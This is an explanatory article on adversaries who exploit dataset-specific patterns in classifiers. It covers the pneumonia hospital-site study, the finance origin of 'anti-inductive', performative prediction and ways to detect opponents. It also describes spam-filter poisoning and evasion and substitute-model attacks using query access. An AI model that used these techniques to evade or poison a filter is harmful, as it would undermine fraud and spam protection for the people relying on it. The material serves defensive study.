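# Anti-inductive adversaries: how opponents exploit patterns that hold only in a model's training data

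## Background: learned patterns and opponents who react to them

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a case, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray, or "spam" or "legitimate" to an email. Machine learning builds a classifier from labeled examples, and the resulting model relies on whatever patterns in those examples predicted the label. Some of these patterns hold only in the hospital, file collection or set of games that supplied the examples. Someone who gains from the model's mistakes can exploit such a pattern by imitating or removing it. An "anti-inductive adversary" is an opponent who does this, and whose reaction to a learned pattern makes the pattern stop holding.

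### What training rewards

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three parts. The learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, on the first. The developers use the second to choose settings and to decide when to stop, and they keep the third back to estimate how the model will do on cases it has not seen. Training itself is a search for the parameters θ that make the average penalty small:

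L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is the i-th example, y_i is its correct label, f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the prediction and the label. The sum doesn't depend on why a feature predicts the label, so a model can lower the penalty by using either a sign of disease or an accident of how the examples were collected.

The held-back test data comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same accidental pattern, so the test does not expose it. A model that has learned the pattern can score highly on the test and then fail at another site. Ordinary overfitting is easier to detect, because a model that has memorised individual training examples does visibly worse on the test data.

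A dataset-specific pattern is a regularity that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Many researchers call it a "spurious feature" or a "shortcut". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. A site-dependent pattern is a dataset-specific pattern tied to the place or equipment that produced the data.

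### Pneumonia and the hospital

A clear example of a site-dependent pattern comes from radiology. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network at Indiana University. They trained image classifiers on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each one on new X-rays from the same source (internal testing) and from elsewhere (external testing).

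Their main score was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen film with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new films from those two hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana. On Mount Sinai's films alone it scored 0.805, and on NIH's alone 0.733. Models trained at only one of the hospitals scored about the same on their own hospital's films (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling the data had therefore barely changed the model's ability to tell sick from healthy within either hospital. The joint score was higher because the model could tell the hospitals apart.

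That ability helped predict the labels because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. Zech and colleagues tested a trivial rule that ignores the image and ranks every film by its hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861. In the published counts, about 91% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH, so the rule usually ranks a random pneumonia film above a random film without pneumonia. Recognizing the hospital also lowers the logarithmic penalty that the study used in training. If a model that predicts the pooled rate of roughly 10% for every film switches to each hospital's own rate, its average penalty falls by about a third, before it has used any information about the lungs.

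A separate classifier, trained to identify the hospital from the film, was right for 99.95% of NIH test films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, though. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH films into 49 regions, an average of almost 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

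This makes it plausible that the pneumonia model used the hospital as evidence, but does not quite prove it, because the real hospitals differed in many ways. So the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the division of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, new films from both | AUC, Indiana |
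|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates are equal, the internal and external scores agree. As the hospital becomes more predictive of the diagnosis, the internal score rises but the Indiana score does not. The evidence for a gap between internal and external scores is strong in all four unequal sets. It is less certain whether the Indiana scores fell, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the error margins are wide.

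The small Indiana sample also limits the other comparisons. Models trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at their own hospital, and across the study internal scores were higher than external ones in three of five comparisons. Mount Sinai's labelling was also looser, because its software counted a film as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. These caveats do not make 0.931 a reliable guide to the joint model's performance in Indiana. To catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases there, a user would have had to accept a false alarm rate (the share of cases without pneumonia that are flagged) of 77%, compared with 29% in the internal test.

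The difficulty can also arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a classifier distinguished portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%, respectively). In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) reported that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution.

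### Opponents, and the word "anti-inductive"

The pneumonia model faced ordinary distribution shift in Indiana. The films there came from outside its training distribution (the process that produced its training examples) for reasons unrelated to the model, and nobody was trying to fool it. An opponent, by contrast, is a person, organisation or program that gains when the model errs and chooses its behaviour with the model in mind. For example, a clinic that earned a fee for every film the model flagged could try to make its films look like Mount Sinai's. The model's errors would then occur where they earned the clinic a fee.

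*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes how email spammers usually respond to a filter by disguising the words that give spam away or padding the message with text that is not typical of spam. Both tactics make the filter's learned association between wording and spam less reliable, and spammers use them because the filter relies on that association.

The term "anti-inductive" came from finance. Induction is inference from past cases to future ones, and Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, on the discussion site LessWrong, that it misleads people about prices. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has come up heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another head, after s heads in n tosses, as (s + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 10/11. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who reasons this way in finance loses money,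 because everybody else saw the nine heads too. If an asset is known to bring unusually good returns, buyers bid up its price until the returns are ordinary. Yudkowsky was writing just after the financial crisis, against the argument that house prices would keep rising because they always had.

He remarked that the word was not standard terminology, and a later commenter credits him with coining it. Six years later, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a looser definition in *The Influenza Of Evil* (2015), which Slate Star Codex Abridged reproduces. He called something anti-inductive if it "fights back against your attempts to understand it". Suppose investors learn that shares are always cheap on Tuesdays. They buy on Tuesdays, and the extra demand raises the price until the bargain is gone. Alexander's second example is closer to classification. Once word gets round that interviewers like experience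 in tropical medicine, all the candidates acquire some, and the experience no longer distinguishes them.

The coin example is wrong if taken literally, as a commenter called behemoth pointed out under the 2009 post. A biased coin stays biased whatever people believe about it, but the price of a bet on it adjusts. A contract that pays one dollar on heads should come to cost about 91 cents, and buying it then brings no expected profit. Yudkowsky added a postscript calling the coin a humorous exaggeration.

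Other commenters questioned the same point. Vilhelm S objected to the claim that mortgage defaults become correlated once investors believe they are not, arguing that belief alone does not make homeowners default together. Cyan replied that it might, because investors who lose money on mortgage bets have mortgages and employees of their own. Another commenter, dankane, pointed out that two shares in the same company will keep moving together no matter how many people notice, because a pattern disappears only if somebody can profit from acting on it.

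An outcome is anti-inductive only if it responds to the prediction, which requires someone with both the means and a reason to change it. When a classifier is used, people generally respond by changing the features rather than the label. For example, an advertiser can reword a message to pass a filter, but the message is still an advertisement. Similarly, someone handling a chest X-ray could alter the markings on the film if they had a reason to, but this would not change the patient's lungs.

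One anonymous commenter proposed extending the idea to every contest between agents that learn, such as bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic. On that view, how long a pattern stays useful depends on which side learns faster. Speakers on Narratives Podcast's *Anti-Inductivity with Suspended Reason, Quinn Lewandowski and Crispy Chicken* (2021) similarly applied the word "anti-inductive" to games, because a player who loses to a winning move can see it and then copy it or work out a counter.

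### Where the research is

"Anti-inductive adversary" is a descriptive phrase, and a search for it will miss nearly all the relevant work, which spans at least three literatures.

Adversarial machine learning, the largest of the three, studies attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learned models, and defences against them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024 when it drew up its taxonomy of attacks. The taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, so it does not cover the pneumonia result. That result belongs to research on shortcut learning, which usually involves no opponent.

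Strategic classification, the third, studies people who change their features to get a decision they want. It differs from adversarial work in the opponent's motive. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue that the usual adversarial defence is needlessly conservative because it assumes the opponent's sole aim is to damage the model's predictions. They instead train against a set of plausible incentives. If the set includes every possible incentive, their method becomes the same as adversarial training, but in their experiments even mild knowledge of what the opponent wanted could help. Their assumption is more realistic for many deployed models, since a spammer, for example, wants advertisements delivered and has no use for a filter that errs at random.

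### What an attacker knows, and when the attack happens

How much damage an opponent can do depends partly on what the opponent knows. Vassilev, in a presentation for NIST, lists white-box attacks, where the opponent has full knowledge of the model, gray-box attacks, where the knowledge is partial, and black-box attacks, where the opponent has none.

- **Full access.** The attacker has the model's structure and parameters, can run a copy privately, and can calculate which change to an input will alter the prediction before trying it on the real system.
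- **Queries only.** The attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs. With enough answers the attacker can train a substitute model that imitates the original, work out an attack on the substitute, and try it on the target, where it will often succeed.
- **No access.** The attacker cannot consult the model at all and has to guess, perhaps by training a substitute on similar data.

"Black-box" often covers both of the last two, so a claim that a model withstands black-box attacks means little unless we know whether the attacker could query the model. Keeping a model secret also protects it less than it appears to when the patterns it learned are specific to a dataset. The hospital pattern was a property of the films and their labels, so anyone with the same data could have found it without access to the pneumonia classifier.

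Attacks also differ in timing. Huang and colleagues separate causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe or deceive the trained model without altering its training. NIST calls the main types poisoning and evasion, respectively. In one poisoning attack that Huang and colleagues demonstrated, the attacker sends a spam filter messages containing a dictionary's worth of ordinary words. After training on these messages as spam, the filter gives those words higher spam scores and starts to block legitimate mail. In an evasion attack, a spammer might pad a message with harmless text to get it past a filter already in use.

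An opponent who exploits a dataset-specific pattern attacks a finished model. The opponent doesn't need to have influenced the training data, because the model learned the pattern without the opponent's help. Attackers who act at this stage are an especially well-studied class, as *SHERLOC* (2026) notes, particularly in computer vision, where they typically alter an image too slightly for a person to see. An opponent who exploits a dataset-specific pattern often doesn't have to keep the changes that small. For example, a spammer can rewrite the whole message as long as the advertisement still reaches the reader.

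## Telling an opponent from ordinary distribution shift

When a deployed model starts making more mistakes, its owner has to find out whether the cases changed for reasons unrelated to the model or because someone is responding to it. The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining on fresh data from a new site will usually fix an ordinary shift, but an opponent will study the retrained model and respond to it too.

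### Cases that depend on the model

Write h for the trained model, x for a case, y for its correct label and ℓ for the penalty. Under ordinary shift the cases come from some distribution Q, and the model's expected penalty is

R_Q(h) = E_{(x,y)~Q} [ℓ(h(x), y)]

Q may look nothing like the training distribution, but the owner faces the same Q whichever model goes into use. Against an opponent, the cases come from a distribution D(h) that the model itself brings about:

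R_D(h) = E_{(x,y)~D(h)} [ℓ(h(x), y)]

Because the distribution of cases, D(h), depends on the model h, replacing h changes the cases as well as the predictions. This undermines the usual practice of choosing a replacement by testing it on past records. Suppose h has been in use for a year and the owner tests a candidate, g, on that year's records. The test estimates how well g does on D(h), but once g is in use, the cases will come from D(g).

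The notation comes from research on performative prediction, which studies models whose use changes the data they meet. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, call a shift endogenous if the model caused it and exogenous if something else did. They argue that real shifts are rarely purely one or the other, and they describe the cases at time t as a mixture:

D_t(h) = (1 − α_t) D(h) + α_t P_t

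P_t is the part that does not depend on the model, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its share. A model usually causes only part of a shift, so its owner has to ask how much.

A model can change the data it predicts even when no opponent is involved. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults. If the bank charges risky borrowers more interest, they become more likely to default, although they gain nothing by it. Traffic forecasts also change the traffic. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls all such changes "performative drift" and contrasts them with changes that no model causes, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions that the subject is more than a new name for Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it). The bank's loans illustrate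 the difference, because predicting a default helps to cause it.

An opponent has a reason to want the error. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, write down the response of someone who knows the model and wants a favourable decision. A person with features x moves to the features x′ that maximise

δ·h(x′) − c(x, x′)

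Here h(x′) is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, δ is the value of that decision to the person, and c is the manipulation cost. Moving everyone in the original population this way produces D(h). The formula also covers honest effort. A loan applicant who raises their income becomes more likely to repay. An applicant who adds a qualification that was only correlated with repayment in the past gets the loan but is no more likely to repay it. Góis and colleagues call the second case gaming, and only the gaming applicant gains from an error.

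### A fraud detector with two clues

Suppose a bank's fraud detector receives two clues about each payment, each pointing to either fraud or honesty. One is a dataset mark, such as a quirk in how the software used for most of the training frauds filled in a form. The other is a stable sign, such as delivery to an address with no link to the cardholder. In the training data, the mark is right for 95% of frauds and 95% of honest payments, the sign is right for 80% of each, and their errors are independent. Fraudsters can fake the mark with no effort but cannot change the sign.

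The detector weighs each clue by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the clue in a fraud divided by the chance of seeing it in an honest payment. A mark that points to fraud has a ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a sign that points to fraud has a ratio of 0.80/0.20 = 4. The ratios of independent clues multiply, and the detector flags a payment when the product is above 1. If the mark points to fraud and the sign to honesty, the product is 19/4 = 4.75. If the mark points to honesty and the sign to fraud, it is 4/19, or about 0.21. The mark therefore decides every case, and removing the sign would not change which payments the detector flags.

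The table covers 10,000 payments, of which 1% are fraudulent. At that rate, a threshold of 1 is the right choice if a missed fraud costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, so the last column uses that ratio to add up the costs.

| Situation | Frauds caught, of 100 | Honest payments flagged, of 9,900 | Accuracy | Cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site | 95 | 495 | 95% | 990 |
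| New site, mark is noise | 50 | 4,950 | 50% | 9,900 |
| Fraudsters fake the mark | 0 | 495 | 94% | 10,395 |
| Detector uses the stable sign only | 80 | 1,980 | 80% | 3,960 |
| No detector | 0 | 0 | 99% | 9,900 |

At the new site, detection falls from 95% to 50%, and the problem is obvious because the detector also flags half of the honest customers. When fraudsters fake the mark, detection falls to zero, but accuracy drops by less than one percentage point because honest customers, who make up 99% of the cases, have not changed their behaviour. The bank is then worse off than with no detector, since it catches no fraud and still pays for 495 false alarms. Yet a comparison by accuracy would still favour this detector over one that uses only the stable sign.

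### Matching pennies and the diagonal argument

The bank might retrain its detector on the attacked payments. In those records, every fraud carries the honest-looking mark, while 5% of honest payments still carry the fraudulent-looking one. The new detector therefore classifies every payment with the fraudulent-looking mark as honest and judges the rest by the sign. It catches 80% of the frauds in those records, with a false alarm rate of 19%, but catches none once the fraudsters put the fraudulent-looking mark back on their payments.

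This is a version of matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who follows any fixed rule, however elaborate, loses every round to an opponent who knows it. The bank can stop playing by ignoring the mark, because the fraudsters have no control over the sign.

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used similar reasoning to argue against the hope of a universal method of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short version. A predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Putnam required the predictor to be computable and to eventually detect every pattern a computer could generate, but no predictor can meet both requirements. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence it never learns by running it at each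 step and writing down a symbol to which it gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) puts the result in terms of prior beliefs: every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

The statisticians Oakes and Dawid made the corresponding point about calibration in 1985. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, describes the sequence that defeats any deterministic forecaster. The event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The average forecast therefore differs from the event's actual frequency by at least 0.5, both on days with forecasts below 0.5 and on the remaining days.

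Legg proves the version closest to classification in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* If a predictor names the next symbol rather than giving probabilities, a sequence that always takes the opposite symbol makes it wrong at every step. The shortest program that generates this sequence is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the predictor, because an attacker can copy the predictor and add an instruction to reverse its answer. In this game, making a model more sophisticated therefore doesn't protect it against someone who has a copy.

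For every deterministic predictor, the diagonal argument constructs a sequence of outcomes that makes every prediction wrong. An opponent has a reason to produce such a sequence, whereas ordinary distribution shift is not aimed at the predictor's errors. Real opponents usually have less freedom than the argument allows. The attacker in the argument chooses the outcome itself, but a fraudster can change only some features of a payment, and the payment is still fraudulent. The argument therefore gives the limit of what an opponent could do with complete control.

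### What randomising guarantees

A player who chooses by coin toss in matching pennies loses half the rounds on average, and no opponent can make that worse if they must choose before seeing the toss. This is a modest guarantee, and Legg points out that an attacker who can estimate a randomised predictor's probabilities will choose the less likely symbol each time, which holds the predictor to about the success rate of blind guessing.

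Online learning, in which an algorithm makes repeated decisions and learns from the results, offers a more general guarantee. The guarantee limits the algorithm's regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. EXP3, a randomised algorithm, chooses repeatedly among k options and is given only the loss of the option it chose. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, cite a bound of √(7Tk ln k) on its regret over T rounds, where the loss in each round is at most 1. With two options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 312, or 0.03 per round. It holds for any sequence of losses, so it doesn't require the future to resemble the past.

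A regret bound is relative, though, so an algorithm can satisfy it while doing badly. Sterkenburg describes a predictor that averages the forecasts of a pool of predictors and shifts weight towards those that have done well. Its total logarithmic penalty exceeds that of any pool member by at most −log w, where w is that member's starting weight. For a pool of 1,024 equally weighted members, the excess is at most 10 bits on every possible sequence. The bound still holds if an opponent makes all the members fail and the average fails with them.

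Arora and colleagues pointed out that regret compares the algorithm with a fixed choice on the losses that actually occurred, even though an opponent who reacts would have produced different losses if the algorithm had chosen differently. In their example, the opponent reacts only to the player's first move. If that move is a particular option, the player incurs a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the player does. Otherwise, the loss is 0 in every round. A player who opens with that option with probability p has an expected loss of about pT over T rounds but zero regret, because all the options have the same loss within each round.

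They proposed policy regret instead, which compares the player's loss with the loss from a fixed choice if the opponent had reacted to that choice from the start. The example shows that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent with an unlimited memory. If the opponent's reactions depend only on the last m rounds, the player can hold each choice for longer than m rounds and see how the opponent's response settles. Policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average per round shrinks towards zero. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) repeats the objection to ordinary regret, and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) again assumes a limited memory. That assumption is hard to defend for fraudsters, who can write down a trick that worked and use it years later.

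The bank made the same mistake when it tested its retrained detector on old records. The 80% detection rate was correct for the payments fraudsters had designed to beat the previous detector.

Randomising helps with calibration too. V'yugin reports Foster and Vohra's result that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can be calibrated, with probability 1, on any sequence. The order of moves also matters here. In Vovk and Shafer's version, the forecaster announces a probability distribution over possible forecasts, the opponent fixes the outcome, and then a random draw selects the forecast. V'yugin adds that if the forecasts stay on a grid with spacing Δ, the opponent can keep pushing the average error back up to at least Δ/4. For forecasts in whole percentages, that is a quarter of a percentage point, which would rarely matter in practice. A more important limitation is that a calibrated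 forecaster can still be useless, like one who always forecasts about 50% in matching pennies.

### Forecasts about the forecast itself

Oakes's sequence defeats every deterministic forecaster, but *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a deterministic algorithm that handles a very similar case reasonably well. The algorithm, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. It requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

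The statement "the price of this statement on day n will be below 80 cents" has a new version for each day. If the price on day n is 70 cents, the statement is true and the share was a bargain, but at 90 cents the statement is false and the share was worthless. The paper proves that the price approaches 80 cents as n grows. Traders buy when it is lower and sell when it is higher, so it ends up too close to 80 cents for them to tell which side it will fall on, and the statement looks to them 80% likely to be true.

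The paper compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are in the claim "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, your confidence in this claim will be below 80%." If you become sure the claim is true, your confidence rises above 80% and makes it false. If you become sure it's false, your confidence falls below 80% and makes it true. The only stable answer is so close to 80% that you can't predict which side of it the scanner's reading will fall on.

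If the threshold is 50 cents instead of 80, the statements follow the rule that Oakes used. Traders can't exploit the logical inductor because their orders have to change continuously with the price. A trader may buy less and less as the price approaches 50 cents, but may not switch abruptly from buying to selling there. A trader who could switch abruptly would separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly, and the paper acknowledges that the statements are easy to judge for anyone who can compute the price precisely enough. The guarantee therefore holds only against opponents who cannot read or use the exact forecast. It also doesn't make the forecast informative, since the price would approach the threshold whatever else the algorithm knew.

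### Is an opponent only the worst case of distribution shift?

There is a case for treating opponents as nothing special. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model that does best on the worst distribution in some set U:

min over h of [ max over Q in U of R_Q(h) ]

If U contains every distribution an opponent could produce, the model's penalty against the opponent cannot exceed this maximum, so the owner doesn't need to know whether an opponent exists. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, take this view of adversarial examples (inputs an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error), calling them another "troubling distribution shift". Góis and colleagues similarly apply known results about worst-case shift to people who game a classifier.

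The fraud example supports the argument. Suppose U contains every possible relation between the mark and fraud, while the stable sign stays as it is. U then includes the case where the mark is noise, and no detector can cost less than 3,960 in that case. The detector that uses only the sign costs 3,960 in every case, so robust optimisation selects it. It is also the right choice against the fraudsters.

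Choosing U is difficult because the owner has to know something about the opponent. The worst distribution in U may not be one an opponent would choose. For the original detector, it puts the honest-looking mark on every fraud and the fraudulent-looking mark on every honest customer, but a fraudster has no reason to change the marks on honest customers. Guarding against this extra possibility does no harm here, but elsewhere such caution can reduce performance, as Ehrenberg and colleagues argued.

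The order of moves matters too. In matching pennies, a player who sees the other's coin before choosing wins every round, although the available moves are the same. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) proves a similar difference for attacks on training data. A learner must estimate an unknown distribution from samples, and an adversary may add a fixed share of false ones. An oblivious adversary changes the source before the samples are drawn, while an adaptive adversary sees the samples before deciding what to add. Some families of distributions can be learned against the oblivious adversary but not the adaptive one, even when both may add the same share. The paper calls its example somewhat contrived. It also notes earlier work showing that, when the data can take only a limited number of values, collecting a larger sample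 and using a random part of it removes the difference. The result proves that order can matter but gives little indication of how often it does in practice.

A worst case also depends on the attacker's limits, and protection under one set of limits can make a model weaker under another. Moayeri and colleagues studied adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs that an attacker has altered within a fixed budget. In a simple linear model with some genuine and some spurious features, a budget for the total size of the alterations made the model rely more on the spurious features, because using more features forces the attacker to spread the budget over all of them. When the limit applied to each feature separately, reliance on the spurious features increased only if they had a larger scale than the genuine ones. The team also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers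 on five benchmarks and found that they relied more on the background of the picture than ordinary classifiers did. An opponent who can replace the whole background would therefore fool them more easily.

The last difference is whether someone can repeat the failure at will. At the training site, 5% of frauds carried the honest-looking mark by chance and got past the detector. The fraudsters exploited this weakness by putting the mark on every fraud. Under ordinary shift, a rare failure stays about as rare as the circumstances that cause it. But an opponent who finds one input that works can send it as often as it is useful, so an average over past cases can badly understate the risk.

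The worst-case argument is convincing when the owner can specify what an opponent might do and realistically guard against all of it. In many applications the owner can do neither and needs evidence about whether the cases are changing in response to the model.

### Signs to check in use

Each of the following signs has possible innocent explanations, so an owner should look for several together.

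The most direct sign of an opponent is that the model's errors favour the people trying to evade it. At the site where the mark was noise, the share of frauds missed and the false alarm rate both rose from 5% to 50%. When fraudsters faked the mark, the detector missed every fraud and the false alarm rate stayed at 5%. Owners should track the two rates separately and check whether the misses cluster where most money is at stake. This requires finding the frauds the model missed, for example by investigating a random sample of the payments it passed. In the worked example, 1,000 such payments would contain on average about half a fraud before the attack and ten or eleven after it. However, a new type of fraud that happened to lack the mark would produce the same result, even if its inventors didn't know the detector existed.

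Detection below chance is stronger evidence of an opponent. A detector with no useful information flags frauds and honest payments equally often, as at the site where the mark was noise. If it flags frauds less often than honest payments, the patterns it relies on have reversed, and an opponent may have reversed them. Suppose the false alarm rate is 5%. A useless detector would miss 59 frauds in a row with probability 0.95^59, just under 5%, so about sixty confirmed frauds with none flagged would be good reason for suspicion. Ordinary shift can also reverse a pattern. A pneumonia model that associates one hospital's style of film with disease could do worse than chance in a region where the sicker patients go to a hospital with the other style. The absence of this sign doesn't rule out an opponent either, because fraudsters who put the fraudulent-looking mark on 5% of their payments, as honest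 customers do by accident, would keep detection exactly at chance.

Failures that follow model releases suggest that the cases depend on h. Ordinary shift would not be expected to follow the owner's release schedule, though a release may coincide with a holiday season or a new product. A better check is to assign accounts at random to one of two models and see whether the cases in the two groups begin to differ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) lists randomised deployment among the conditions that help researchers estimate the effect of predictions, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) examines when the data can identify that effect. Their methods are for predictions that change outcomes but not features, whereas an opponent typically changes features but not outcomes, so only the idea of a randomised comparison carries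 over. A difference between the groups would show that people are responding to the model, but the owner would still have to ask who gains. Fraudsters who learn a trick on one group of accounts may also use it on the other, which would hide the difference.

Another sign of an opponent is that the gains from retraining fade. If the cases have moved to a new but steady distribution, a model retrained on recent data should keep performing well. Against an opponent, it works only until the opponent finds a new trick. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) analyses an adversary who adapts after a fixed delay, and concludes that the losses of a policy with a fixed threshold grow in proportion to time. This result is theoretical and doesn't estimate how quickly real opponents adapt. The gains don't always fade, since Lee and Zrnic prove that repeated retraining can settle down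 when the data respond only mildly to the model.

Gradual drift also reduces the gains from retraining over time. To distinguish it from an opponent, the owner can keep running the retired model on new cases without acting on its output. When the fraudsters in the example put the fraudulent-looking mark back to get past the retrained detector, the retired detector would have caught every one of them. With ordinary drift, there is no reason to expect an old model to improve after it has been replaced.

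## Finding the dataset-specific patterns a model relies on

The signs described above appear only after someone has begun to exploit the model. Before release, an owner can find evidence of most dataset-specific patterns by examining the training data and the finished model. The usual test of accuracy on held-out cases is a poor way to find these patterns, however large the test set.

### Why a held-out sample misses them

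Suppose two models, g and h, give different answers only on some set of cases A. Count a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0, and write P for the training distribution. The two error rates can then differ by at most the share of cases that fall in A:

|R_P(g) − R_P(h)| ≤ P(A)

Suppose model g answers "hummingbird" exactly when a picture contains one, while model h also gives that answer for any picture of a bird feeder. They disagree only on pictures of feeders without hummingbirds. If the source of the pictures never supplies one of these, the probability of drawing one, P(A), is zero, and the models get the same score on a held-out sample of any size from that source. But an opponent can take as many such pictures as they like.

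When the pattern sometimes fails within the source, a model that relies on it can even score higher on the test than one that doesn't. At the training site, for example, the fraud detector that used the dataset mark was more accurate than the one that used only the stable sign.

Collecting a more representative sample solves part of the problem. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of a model that sorts pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the link between signature and label is an accident of how the pictures were collected, and a better sample would remove it. But waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so the background would correlate with the label even in a perfect sample. Whether using the background is a mistake depends on the task,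 so before an audit, the model's owner should write down which features it is meant to use.

### Hold out whole sites and periods

A simple first check is to test whether a model can identify the source of an input. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) applied this check to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour slides from many hospitals. Using slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer, the researchers trained networks to predict which hospital each slide came from. The average AUC for separating one hospital's slides from the rest was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Networks that received only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so most of the information about the hospital was in the images.

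Hospitals differ in how they preserve, stain and scan tissue. Standard colour corrections left the average AUC above 0.85 for every cancer. *Biased data, biased AI* reports a similar result for 8,579 slides from the same collection, which more than 140 institutions supplied. Features from a network trained on non-medical pictures identified the institution with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for features from a network trained to classify cancers on this collection.

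A model may be able to identify the hospital a slide came from without using that information in its predictions. To test whether models used it, Howard and colleagues compared two forms of cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Ordinary cross-validation could put slides from one hospital in both the training and test parts, whereas what they call preserved-site cross-validation kept all of a hospital's slides in the same part. An optimisation program grouped the hospitals so that each part had a similar share of patients with the characteristic the model was to predict.

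They tried this for 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, and keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 characteristics that looked predictable under ordinary cross-validation, 51 scored lower when the hospitals were separate, and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUC for predicting a breast cancer patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about as good as guessing. Predictions of tumour grade, which pathologists judge from the tissue itself, hardly changed. The hospital was identifiable in all these cases, so the first check alone would have made the grade predictions look as suspect as the ancestry predictions.

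A lower score doesn't always mean that the model relied on an accidental pattern in the data. If a real biological link is present at only one hospital, a model trained without that hospital's data can't learn it. Howard and colleagues also warn that some mutations were so rare that chance could have affected the results. For colorectal cancer, a few hospitals supplied so many of the slides that the program could not always divide them into balanced parts.

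The owner can apply the same approach to time by training on cases up to some date and testing on later ones. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe several earlier studies in which malware detectors scored too high because the researchers had mixed past and present samples. A detector trained on such a mix learns from programs that did not yet exist when it would have had to make its decisions.

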